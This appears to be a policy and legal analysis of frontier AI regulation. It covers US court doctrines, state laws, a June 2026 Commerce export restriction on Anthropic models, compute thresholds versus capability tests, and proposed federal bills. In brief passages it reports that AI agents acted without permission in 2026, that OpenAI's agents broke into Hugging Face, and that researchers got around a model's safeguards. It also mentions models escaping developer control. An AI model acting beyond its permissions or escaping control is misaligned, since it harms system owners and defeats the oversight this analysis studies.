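The major questions doctrine is probably a stronger constraint on a domestic AI rule than the count of three suggests. The principal dissent argued for a foreign affairs exception, and the dissenters had joined major questions decisions before. They could well do so again in a case about testing models in California, though an export restriction would be a harder case for them.

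The testing rule might still survive under the short statute. In the coal and tariff cases, officials had found a new use for an old law, whereas a Congress that passed a law on frontier AI safety would obviously have expected rules on that subject. Tests for five or six developers would also cost little compared with the tariffs, which had brought in more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review. But if the agency also kept a model off the market until it was satisfied with the results, the developer could argue that Congress never mentioned such a power. Under the detailed statute, the agency could cite the list of measures. If the list included tests but not a power to block release, the agency would lose the argument over blocking release too, perhaps more quickly than under the short statute.

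### Who decides what the words mean?

From 1984, under a precedent called *Chevron*, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats. The law allowed the government to require observers but did not make clear that this fishery had to pay for them. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

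The Court also recognised that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a choice to an agency, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks only that the agency has stayed within the limits of its power and has reasoned properly.

An AI testing rule could raise the fishermen's dispute again, because somebody has to pay outside testers. Under the short statute, a judge would decide whether "ensure" lets the agency make developers pay, and what counts as "frontier AI", a phrase whose meaning changes every few months. The detailed statute could specify who pays and expressly let the agency define "frontier AI". If the agency then lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and explained why the criteria supported the change, a judge would have little reason to choose another number.

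South Korea's Article 32 would do fairly well by this standard, and the extra risk criteria in the Korean decree would do worse. But a court would apply the standard only if somebody brought a case, and American courts hear some complaints much more readily than others.

### Who can sue, and for how long?

American courts are better at stopping an agency from tightening the rules than at making it act. A developer that has to obey a rule can nearly always challenge it, but a member of the public who thinks the rule is too weak must show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the harm is a future accident. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have also presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. Fixed deadlines in a statute help because a court can order an agency to do what Congress has required by a certain date, as the lawsuits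 over air quality showed.

*Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) gave companies more time to challenge agency rules. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota that opened in 2018, sued over a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The usual limit for suing the government is six years, which the lower courts had counted from the rule's publication. The Supreme Court counted from the day the rule first injured the company. If an agency issued its testing rule in 2028 and a developer entered the market in 2034, the developer could challenge the rule until 2040.

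This default would apply under the short statute. Congress could avoid it in the detailed statute by setting its own deadline, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which generally allows 60 days from publication. Late challenges are also less of a problem for a threshold that changes every year or two, because the agency will usually have replaced it by then. The duty to test would probably remain in force for much longer, so protecting it from late challenges matters more.

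### Who can fire the regulator?

Careful drafting helps an agency with all of these challenges, but it can no longer protect the agency's leaders from dismissal by the President. On 29 June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. Congress had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump had fired two Democratic commissioners without claiming any of these grounds, telling one that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

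The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President. In its view, officials who make binding rules, investigate companies and enforce the law use that power on the President's behalf, so the President must be able to remove them. Voters can then hold the President responsible. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners and become the basis for many independent agencies.

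The Court left open whether the same rule covers the Federal Reserve. Ballotpedia reports that on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep in place an order that stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continued. An AI regulator would look much more like the FTC than a central bank. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by ABA Journal, said the opinion's broad language might also weaken the protection of ordinary civil servants, who at an AI agency would include the people running the tests.

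A body that only tested models and published its findings might keep some protection from removal by the president, because the Court did not extend its rule to offices without executive power. But such a body couldn't order a developer to do anything. Congress can still require reviews, deadlines and published reasons from an agency that has executive power, and courts can still enforce those requirements, but Congress can't stop a new president from replacing the people who write the reasons.

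### How three states delegated

State agencies don't face these limits in the same form, because each state has its own constitution and rules about delegation. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier developers, but they delegated different amounts of authority to agencies.

California's legislature kept most of the decisions in SB 53 for itself. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year and recommend changes, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Legislators can ignore this expert advice, but receiving it regularly should make the law easier to update.

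They may soon have a reason to act. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a study cited by Schwab and colleagues found that the law doesn't require them to report near misses and has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to qualify on their own. A regulator with general rule-making power could probably fix both problems in a few months, but California will need a new law to fix them.

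New York gave officials more room. Its RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to carry out the act. But New York's courts have a doctrine similar to the major questions doctrine. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a ban on smoking in many indoor public places because health officials had made a policy choice that the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this ban. If the new office tried to restore it by regulation, a developer could cite *Boreali* to challenge the rule.

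Any power that Illinois' frontier AI law, SB 315, gives to state officials has to satisfy an unusually specific test. In *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), the Illinois Supreme Court required the legislature to identify whom an agency may regulate, what harm it should prevent and what general means it may use. The detailed statute in the example identifies all three, while the short one identifies little more than whom the agency may regulate.

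### Eighteen days in June

The US federal government has no frontier AI statute of either kind, but in June 2026 it imposed a tighter restriction than any of these states had. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary government reviews of frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licence requirement, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models.

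A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

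Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that their method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge which account was right.

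The restriction ended in stages. A second letter on 26 June let selected American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases, but gave no details. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* treats Lutnick's letter as the start of official control over the release of frontier models. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the restriction on both models, and Anthropic announced, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access the next day.

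The Commerce Department imposed the restriction much faster than any regulator in Seoul, Tokyo or Brussels has tightened a frontier rule, and removed it in less time than a Korean ministry normally allows for public comment on a notice. The restriction was both a safety measure and a constraint on business, but it had no published standard that a developer could have tried to meet.

### What was the legal basis?

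Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's was new because it covered every foreign national in the world.

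Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a poor fit for a ban that also covered Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers.

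Both grounds require an export, and this is the weakest part of the government's case. When a user abroad sends a question to a computer in the United States and gets an answer, the model's weights do not move. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as not being an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

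The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough. Export rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but hardly a ban on all use of the model by foreigners.

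Officials also disagreed about the procedure. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary.

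### Why courts could do little

An ordinary agency that banned a product by letter, without notice, comment or published evidence, would expect to lose in court. Export control officials face much less legal risk, because Congress exempted most of their work from the Administrative Procedure Act. The statute, as published on govinfo, the government's online law library, exempts that work from the Act's sections on public comment and judicial review, with two exceptions.

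The exemption removes the comment period and also excludes the section under which courts normally strike down "arbitrary" decisions. The Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the same section. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers, but the Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds.

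Judges are also reluctant to overrule the government on national security. In a separate dispute, the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. A federal appeals court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, finding that the secretary had stayed within his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Earlier in the case, the court had stressed that it would not lightly override the department's judgment during an active military conflict.

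Timing also kept any judge from deciding whether the June order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and relied partly on the major questions doctrine. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that the company dropped the case once access returned. Without a ruling, the department could send another letter on the same theory. A developer that wanted to test the theory would have to litigate against the office that decides on its licences, while its product stayed off the market.

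The challenge might have succeeded on better facts. The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine in the tariff case would have asked where Congress had clearly authorised control over remote access to AI. The three who relied on ordinary meaning might have doubted that answering a question is an "export". But all six were ruling on a different statute, and a court that accepted the government's account of the danger could easily have let the order stand until the dispute was over.

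### Should judges insist on a vote?

Supporters of these limits argue that elected legislators should make the most important decisions. Gorsuch wrote in the tariff case that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress alone and that the major questions doctrine protects that power from the executive. Deciding which AI models the public may use would affect national security, scientific research and a large part of the economy. Voters can more easily punish a senator for a bad law than find out who wrote a bad agency rule. A law that needed votes from both parties may also last longer than President Biden's reporting order did.

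Such limits also restrain presidents who want weaker safety rules. If a future administration claimed that an old trade law allowed it to cancel every state's AI legislation, the states would make the same argument that defeated the tariffs.

The objection is that Congress acts too slowly for this subject. In her dissent in *West Virginia v. EPA*, Justice Kagan pointed out that legislators often know too little to regulate well and delegate because they are aware of it. If judges doubt every broad phrase in a statute, an agency facing a new danger may spend years in court while developers release several new models, or it may choose a weaker rule that is easier to defend.

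This objection is persuasive for powers that agencies have to find in old statutes, but less so for a new law. Congress can tell an agency to define covered models, list the tests and orders the agency may use, and require it to revisit the threshold every year. The Supreme Court doesn't require Congress to set a permanent threshold. Such a law is not especially difficult to draft, and the detailed statute in the example would fit on a few pages. Passing it through both chambers is harder, and Congress had apparently not done so by early December 2026.

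Until Congress acts, the government still has its export powers. Rasser argues that officials without a suitable statute reach for blunt emergency tools, and what happened in June is a good example. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the "voluntary" reviews as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, so the government may get its tests before release without a testing law. The doctrines restrain an agency most when it publishes a draft, invites comments and explains its decision. Courts review a secret letter to one company far less, so judges who want Congress to decide may be leaving the decision to the commerce secretary in the meantime.

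## What do developers lose when rules can change quickly?

Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026, and it could not have predicted the letter from any published rule. Legal certainty requires rules that are public, clear, stable enough to plan by and not retroactive. Even if the government was right about the danger, the company did not have that certainty.

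The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described these qualities in *The Morality of Law* (1964) through the story of a king who fails to make law in eight ways. His mistakes include keeping his rules secret, writing them so badly that nobody understands them, backdating them, and changing them so often that his subjects cannot adjust. Fuller thought frequent changes did much the same harm as retroactive laws, because both upset plans people have already made. But he also thought stability was the quality least suited to being fixed in a constitutional rule.

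Rules for frontier AI might be stable enough if they stay the same for the length of a training run. A run at the Korean compute threshold can take about three months, which is longer than a minister needs to revise the risk criteria by notice. The criteria could therefore change while a developer is still training a model.

### Three complaints in one

Companies tend to use "regulatory uncertainty" to describe several different problems. A company may not know whether a rule covers it or what the rule requires, or it may know both but doubt that the answers will still hold next year. Only this last doubt comes from how quickly officials can change rules.

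South Korea's frontier rules are vaguest about which models they cover. According to Eichen's 2026 guide to the act for IAPP, a model must not only meet the compute threshold but also use state-of-the-art technology and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. A developer can calculate its compute in advance, but whether its technology is still state of the art when training ends depends partly on what its rivals release.

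A company that modifies another developer's model can also take over that developer's duties. One official example of such a modification has a numerical limit, a third of the model's parameters. Another, fine-tuning that changes the system's risk profile, has no numerical limit, so the company has to guess whether its changes qualify.

The duties are much clearer. According to Eichen, a developer must update its risk assessments every quarter and have them done by people independent of its development and marketing teams. It must tell the ministry about a safety incident within 24 hours, then send a first response report within seven days and a resolution report within 15. The 2025 draft allowed seven days to report a serious incident, so a developer that had built its procedures around it would have had to redo them within months. Eichen expects the guidance to keep changing.

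Clear duties are of limited use to a company that doesn't know whether they apply to it. Japan's working group warned that such companies would hold back. This is a good argument for defining clearly which companies are covered, but it has little bearing on how often the government may change the definition, as long as companies can always tell whether they are covered.

### When is a rule worth writing?

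Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares two ways of giving a law its content. Officials settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge or regulator applies it to what somebody did.

A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because officials have to study the conduct in advance. But a standard takes more work to use, because each company has to figure out what it requires and somebody has to judge each case. Writing a rule therefore makes sense when the same conduct recurs often.

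Suppose that a rule on testing AI models costs $5 million to write and $50,000 each time a company and the regulator apply it to a model, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $250,000 each time they apply it. These numbers and the two groups of companies in the table are invented. One group makes 1,000 decisions a year about ordinary AI products. The other is six frontier developers that each release two models a year, which makes 12 decisions.

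| Total cost over five years | 12 decisions a year | 1,000 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, written once | $8 million | $255 million |
| Rule, rewritten every year | $28 million | $275 million |
| Standard | $16 million | $1,251 million |

For ordinary products the rule is far cheaper, even if officials rewrite it every year. For frontier models it is cheaper only if it lasts. With 12 decisions a year, the rule saves $2.4 million a year in application costs, and officials avoid $0.2 million a year for writing the standard. If they have to rewrite the rule every T years, at $5 million each time, it pays only if

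5 / T < 2.4 + 0.2

so the rule has to last nearly two years. Officials could hardly promise that for a detailed testing procedure in 2026.

But some parts of a law cost less than $5 million to revise. If officials replaced only the compute threshold each year, at $200,000 a time, the rule would cost $8.8 million over five years, only slightly more than half the cost of the standard. So it could make sense to combine a precise threshold that changes often with broadly worded safety duties that change rarely.

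The calculation leaves out how companies behave. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules. Companies also know their own costs better than a regulator does, so under a standard of "appropriate" safety measures, a developer can claim that a useful safeguard is too expensive. However, an outdated rule that nobody rewrites has a low cost in the table, even though it may allow developers to release dangerous models.

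### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied this debate to frontier AI. They recommended that governments start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and move towards detailed rules as good practice becomes clearer. Some requirements could already be specific, including the categories of information that developers report.

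Their main argument is that officials can judge a developer's safety measures more easily than they can design them. The companies have most of the expertise, and many safety practices are still new. A regulator that prescribed one method too early might stop developers from finding a better one. Companies may also follow the wording of a detailed rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it designed diesel cars to pass emissions tests they would have failed on the road.

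The history of nuclear power partly supports regulating by principles rather than detailed rules. American regulators began with detailed technical requirements, then moved towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents. But nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, since the military had developed the technology. AI regulators have less expertise than the industry, which makes it harder for them to write detailed rules or enforce vague ones.

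Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty because there are only a handful of them and they are worth billions. This is mostly right, since a company that can afford a frontier training run can also afford lawyers to keep track of the rules. The assumption is weaker for companies near the boundary of what the rules cover, such as a start-up that wants to fine-tune a powerful model and can't tell whether it would inherit the developer's duties.

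The approach also depends on officials scrutinising companies closely. Schuett and colleagues call for access to information, independent testing and perhaps regulators based permanently in developers' offices. They accept that principles cost more to enforce than rules and can lead to arbitrary decisions. A government that adopted broad principles but suspended investigations would give developers little certainty and learn almost nothing about what they do.

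They would prefer more detailed rules if adequate safety measures existed, if people outside the companies could invent new measures as well as those inside, or if legal certainty were a key aim. Since 2024 the first condition has come closer to being met for some duties, such as incident reporting, for which several governments have set deadlines. It still looks far from being met for containing AI agents during tests, given how many agents acted without permission in 2026.

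### Compute thresholds and capability tests

Much of the later argument has been about which models a law should cover. A compute threshold appeals to developers because they can tell before training begins whether the law will cover their model. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company must be able to tell whether a duty applies before it has to comply. A duty that begins before training therefore can't depend on capabilities that nobody can measure until later.

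Compute only roughly indicates capability, and capability only roughly indicates risk. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. According to 日本時事新聞, a member of the Japanese working group wanted the law to classify models by measured capability as well, because they expected compute needs to fall.

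Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested another solution in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The law would cover companies with very large AI development programmes, whatever the size of each model. A company knows its own spending, so it would seldom be surprised to find that the law applied to it. But a small company could build a dangerous model with cheaper methods and stay outside the law.

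A capability test tracks the danger more closely but gives people more to argue about. Suppose the law covers any model that solves at least half of 40 hacking tasks, and a model would solve 45 percent in the long run. If its results on the tasks are independent, it has about a one in three chance of reaching the threshold by luck. With 400 tasks, the chance falls to about one in 40. Adding tasks does not settle other disputes, such as which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

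ITIF wants both clarity and testing, which are hard to combine. It asked for definitions that are narrow enough to exclude ordinary software, clear enough for developers to rely on, and likely to remain stable as technology changes. But it also wants to replace the compute threshold, the clearest number in Korea's safety rules, with tests after release. With those tests alone, a developer might not learn that its model is a problem until customers depend on it.

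Kaplow separates how complicated a law is from when officials decide its content. A compute threshold is a simple rule. A capability test can also be a rule, though a complicated one, if officials publish the method, the permitted tools and the pass mark in advance. They would have to keep the test tasks secret so that developers could not train their models on them, but they could publish similar examples for practice. If officials decide after a release which test matters, the developer faces a standard.

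The most sensible arrangement uses compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which of them have further duties. Schuett and colleagues describe compute thresholds as a first filter of this kind. A developer would know before training that it had to run the tests, even if it couldn't predict the results. The law would still need another way to cover models below the threshold, such as the EU's power to designate them.

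In South Korea, a model's potential for widespread harm helps determine whether the safety duties apply, and one of those duties is to assess the model's risks. The ministry therefore has to judge how dangerous a model could be before any developer is required to provide a risk assessment. A developer with worrying internal results has little reason to volunteer them.

### Does uncertainty reduce investment?

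Economists expect uncertainty to delay investments that a company can't reverse. For example, an AI product might cost $10 million to develop and have equal chances of earning $16 million if a planned rule doesn't cover it and $6 million if it does. Investing now has an expected profit of $1 million. If the company waits until it knows the rule, it will invest only if the product isn't covered, and its expected profit rises to $3 million before the cost of delay. The company may therefore delay a product it expects to be profitable if waiting costs less than $2 million.

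By the same reasoning, a frontier developer is usually better off investing. If it delayed for a year, it could lose its place among the leading companies, which is probably worth far more than a few safety reports would cost.

Evidence from other industries supports the general theory. Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook's *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012) covers elections in 48 countries between 1980 and 2005. Companies invested on average 4.8 percent less in election years than in other years, after allowing for economic conditions and growth opportunities. Many election dates are fixed in advance, so a weak economy can't explain all of the drop. But the study measures political uncertainty of every kind, and companies may only have postponed some of the investment.

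Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, measured policy uncertainty with an index based on American newspaper coverage. Investment fell when uncertainty rose, and it fell most among companies whose investments were hard to reverse. That difference between companies makes the result more convincing, though a recession can increase uncertainty and reduce investment at the same time. The index also can't distinguish a vague rule from one that changes too often.

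Many American states require electricity companies to get a share of their power from renewable sources. Kira Fabrizio's *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (2013) found that these requirements attracted less investment in states that had previously passed and then repealed a reform of their electricity markets. The earlier repeal seems to have made investors trust the new rules less. AI developers may react differently, because the renewable requirements created demand for the investors' product, while a safety rule creates costs. A developer that expects a safety rule to be repealed may invest more in its models and less in safety.

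The study closest to frontier AI, Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), is about medical devices. Stern found that the first company to seek US approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited about seven months, or 34 percent, longer than later applicants. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, but approval times fell once the regulator had published objective guidelines. Smaller companies were also less likely to go first. AI developers don't need this kind of approval in most places, so we can infer little about them from the size of the delay. The effect of the guidelines is more relevant because it suggests regulators can reduce uncertainty without weakening the rules.

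Other companies invest even when they don't know the future rules. For *Regulatory Uncertainty: A Reason to Postpone Investments? Not Necessarily* (2009), Volker Hoffmann and two colleagues studied German power companies during the early years of European carbon trading. They found that some invested despite the uncertainty, partly to secure resources before their competitors did. These were case studies of one industry, so they cannot show how common the behaviour is, but AI developers would have a similar motive to buy chips early.

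Nobody seems to have measured how frontier developers react to changeable safety rules. The available evidence suggests that such rules do some harm, mainly to smaller companies and to investments that can wait. This is a better argument for clearly exempting small companies from the frontier rules than for freezing the rules. Freezing them would not protect developers from surprises either, since a government without a usable rule may send another letter like the one Anthropic received.

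### Remedies and their limits

With an advance ruling, a company learns before launch whether a law covers its product. In South Korea, a ministry offers something close to this for high-impact AI, but Eichen notes that its confirmation is only administrative guidance and does not bind a court. The confirmation would be more useful if it at least bound the ministry. The American tax authority, for example, generally honours a private ruling for the taxpayer who requested it, provided the taxpayer disclosed the facts accurately.

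There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could answer every request for an advance ruling. It should publish at least a summary of each answer, or the rulings could turn into private deals. Rulings would also have to expire when a developer changes its model in an important way. They solve the problem of coverage quite well but don't tell a company how to comply.

Transition periods give companies time to learn what compliance requires. The right length depends on the duty. A developer can start reporting incidents within days, but may need many months to protect its models against theft by a foreign government. A single deadline for all duties will be too late for some and too early for others. Postponing a deadline also penalizes companies that prepared on time, as happened when the EU delayed its high-risk rules.

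Models trained before a rule changes need separate treatment. If a government lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, a company may already have trained a model using 3 x 10^25 FLOP. It can still test that model and report incidents, but it can't go back and keep records of a training run that ended last year. The new rule should require only what the company can still do. Exempting old models would be simpler for developers, but it would leave the public exposed to models that the government now considers dangerous.

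A safe harbour lets a company satisfy the law by following a named practice. In the EU, companies that follow certain official standards are presumed to comply. Eichen describes a similar provision in the Korean guidance for high-impact AI. A company that uses such a system without materially changing it can adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanations and user protection. Small companies gain most because they don't have to repeat work that a larger company has already done.

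Safe harbours are riskier for frontier models. Once a practice guarantees compliance, developers have less reason to look for a better one, and a company can stay protected by following a practice that is known to no longer work. The protection should therefore lapse after about a year unless the regulator renews it. It should also end for any developer with evidence that the practice fails on its own model.

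Regulators can best reduce doubts about how long a rule will last by publishing the criteria for changing it. For instance, a regulator could announce that it will lower the compute threshold if two models below it pass a named hacking test. A developer just under the threshold could then run the test itself and anticipate a change. The Korean ministry's grounds for extending its pause, international standards and market conditions, offer little help because they could justify almost any decision.

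Criteria can't cover every danger, so a government will still want to act outside them in an emergency. They also give developers near the threshold a reason to make their models look weaker on the named test. In ordinary cases, though, publishing a draft change with enough time to comment already removes much of the surprise. The month that the Japan Association of New Economy wanted for Japan's Basic Plan seems reasonable for most changes to technical rules.

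## Would a dedicated frontier AI regulator do better?

A regulator needs staff who know frontier models well to write criteria for a threshold, answer requests for rulings and check that a safe harbour still works. Korea's science ministry would have to find such people while also promoting the industry. A dedicated regulator would have its own experts and budget, and its main job would be to supervise the few companies that build these models. The EU's AI Office comes closest so far, though it is part of the Commission and supervises other AI products too.

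*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, made an early case for special rules for frontier AI. It argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that copies spread quickly once someone publishes or steals a model. It recommended a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that officials can see what developers are building, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

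### Permits, tests and emergency orders

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill that would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The bill sorted AI systems into tiers, largely by training compute, and would have required developers to get permits for the riskier ones. A company with a harmless specialised tool, such as a weather forecasting system, could have used a short form to avoid the full process.

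The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is stricter. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's approval to develop or release other advanced models, and the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet.

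Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have moved away from licensing. Their 2023 framework proposed an independent body to license and audit developers of models like GPT-4, with conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part and hand over information on request, but their models would not have to pass the tests. Developers that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.

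A compulsory test without a pass mark is much weaker than a licence. Officials would still learn about a model before the public could use it, which neither the Korean nor the Japanese act provides for.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would spread the work more widely. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules and license private "independent verification organisations" to assess the largest developers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

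One weakness of the FRONTIER Act is how its thresholds can be changed. According to its summary, the Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary doesn't mention lowering them. Without that power, the regulator could narrow the law by rule but would have to go back to Congress if better algorithms brought a dangerous capability below 10^26 FLOP.

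The other weakness is the safety benchmark, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring the public $100 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so a verifier who simply compared the two would pass it. Aviation regulators, by contrast, require aircraft designers to show that a failure that would destroy the plane is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, however useful the plane is.

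The bill's emergency powers are better designed. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A full written finding would allow a suspension of 90 days, which could be renewed. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single day's penalty could be nearly 500 times the Korean maximum.

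Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, makes blocking a model harder. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The harm would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

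| Proposal | Regulator | Before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy (2024) | New administration | Permit for riskier systems | Emergency orders |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | Department of Energy | Compulsory testing, no pass mark | Daily fines for releasing without taking part |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Public report, plus a private verifier for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary's order for 45 or 90 days |
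| Sanders and Casar (2026) | New Department of AI | Government approval | Orders to disconnect, change or disable |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Department of Commerce | Safety tests and reviews by outside evaluators | Order from a federal judge |

Few of the proposals explain how the regulator would be funded, but Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would fund a new authority from the fees companies pay for a charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Fees would protect the agency from a hostile budget committee. However, Jayapal would have Congress itself approve any company worth $1 billion or more, which seems likely to attract lobbyists.

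Independence is even rarer. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's regulator, who would sit inside a department that exists largely to promote American business, so the arrangement would resemble Korea's. Moving the regulator to a separate commission would help less than it once would have, because the president can now dismiss commissioners at will.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

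OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Some regulation was probably coming anyway, and one federal law could spare the company several state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the governance framework OpenAI had published in June specified preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, far more fully than the thresholds, measurement methods or assessors. Preemption is the part of the framework that would relieve OpenAI of duties.

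Anthropic has changed its position more than once. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company's June framework was modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration and would have let an agency block or withdraw dangerous models. The rules would have covered developers using more than 10^25 FLOP of compute that had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. The government would have reviewed these criteria every year.

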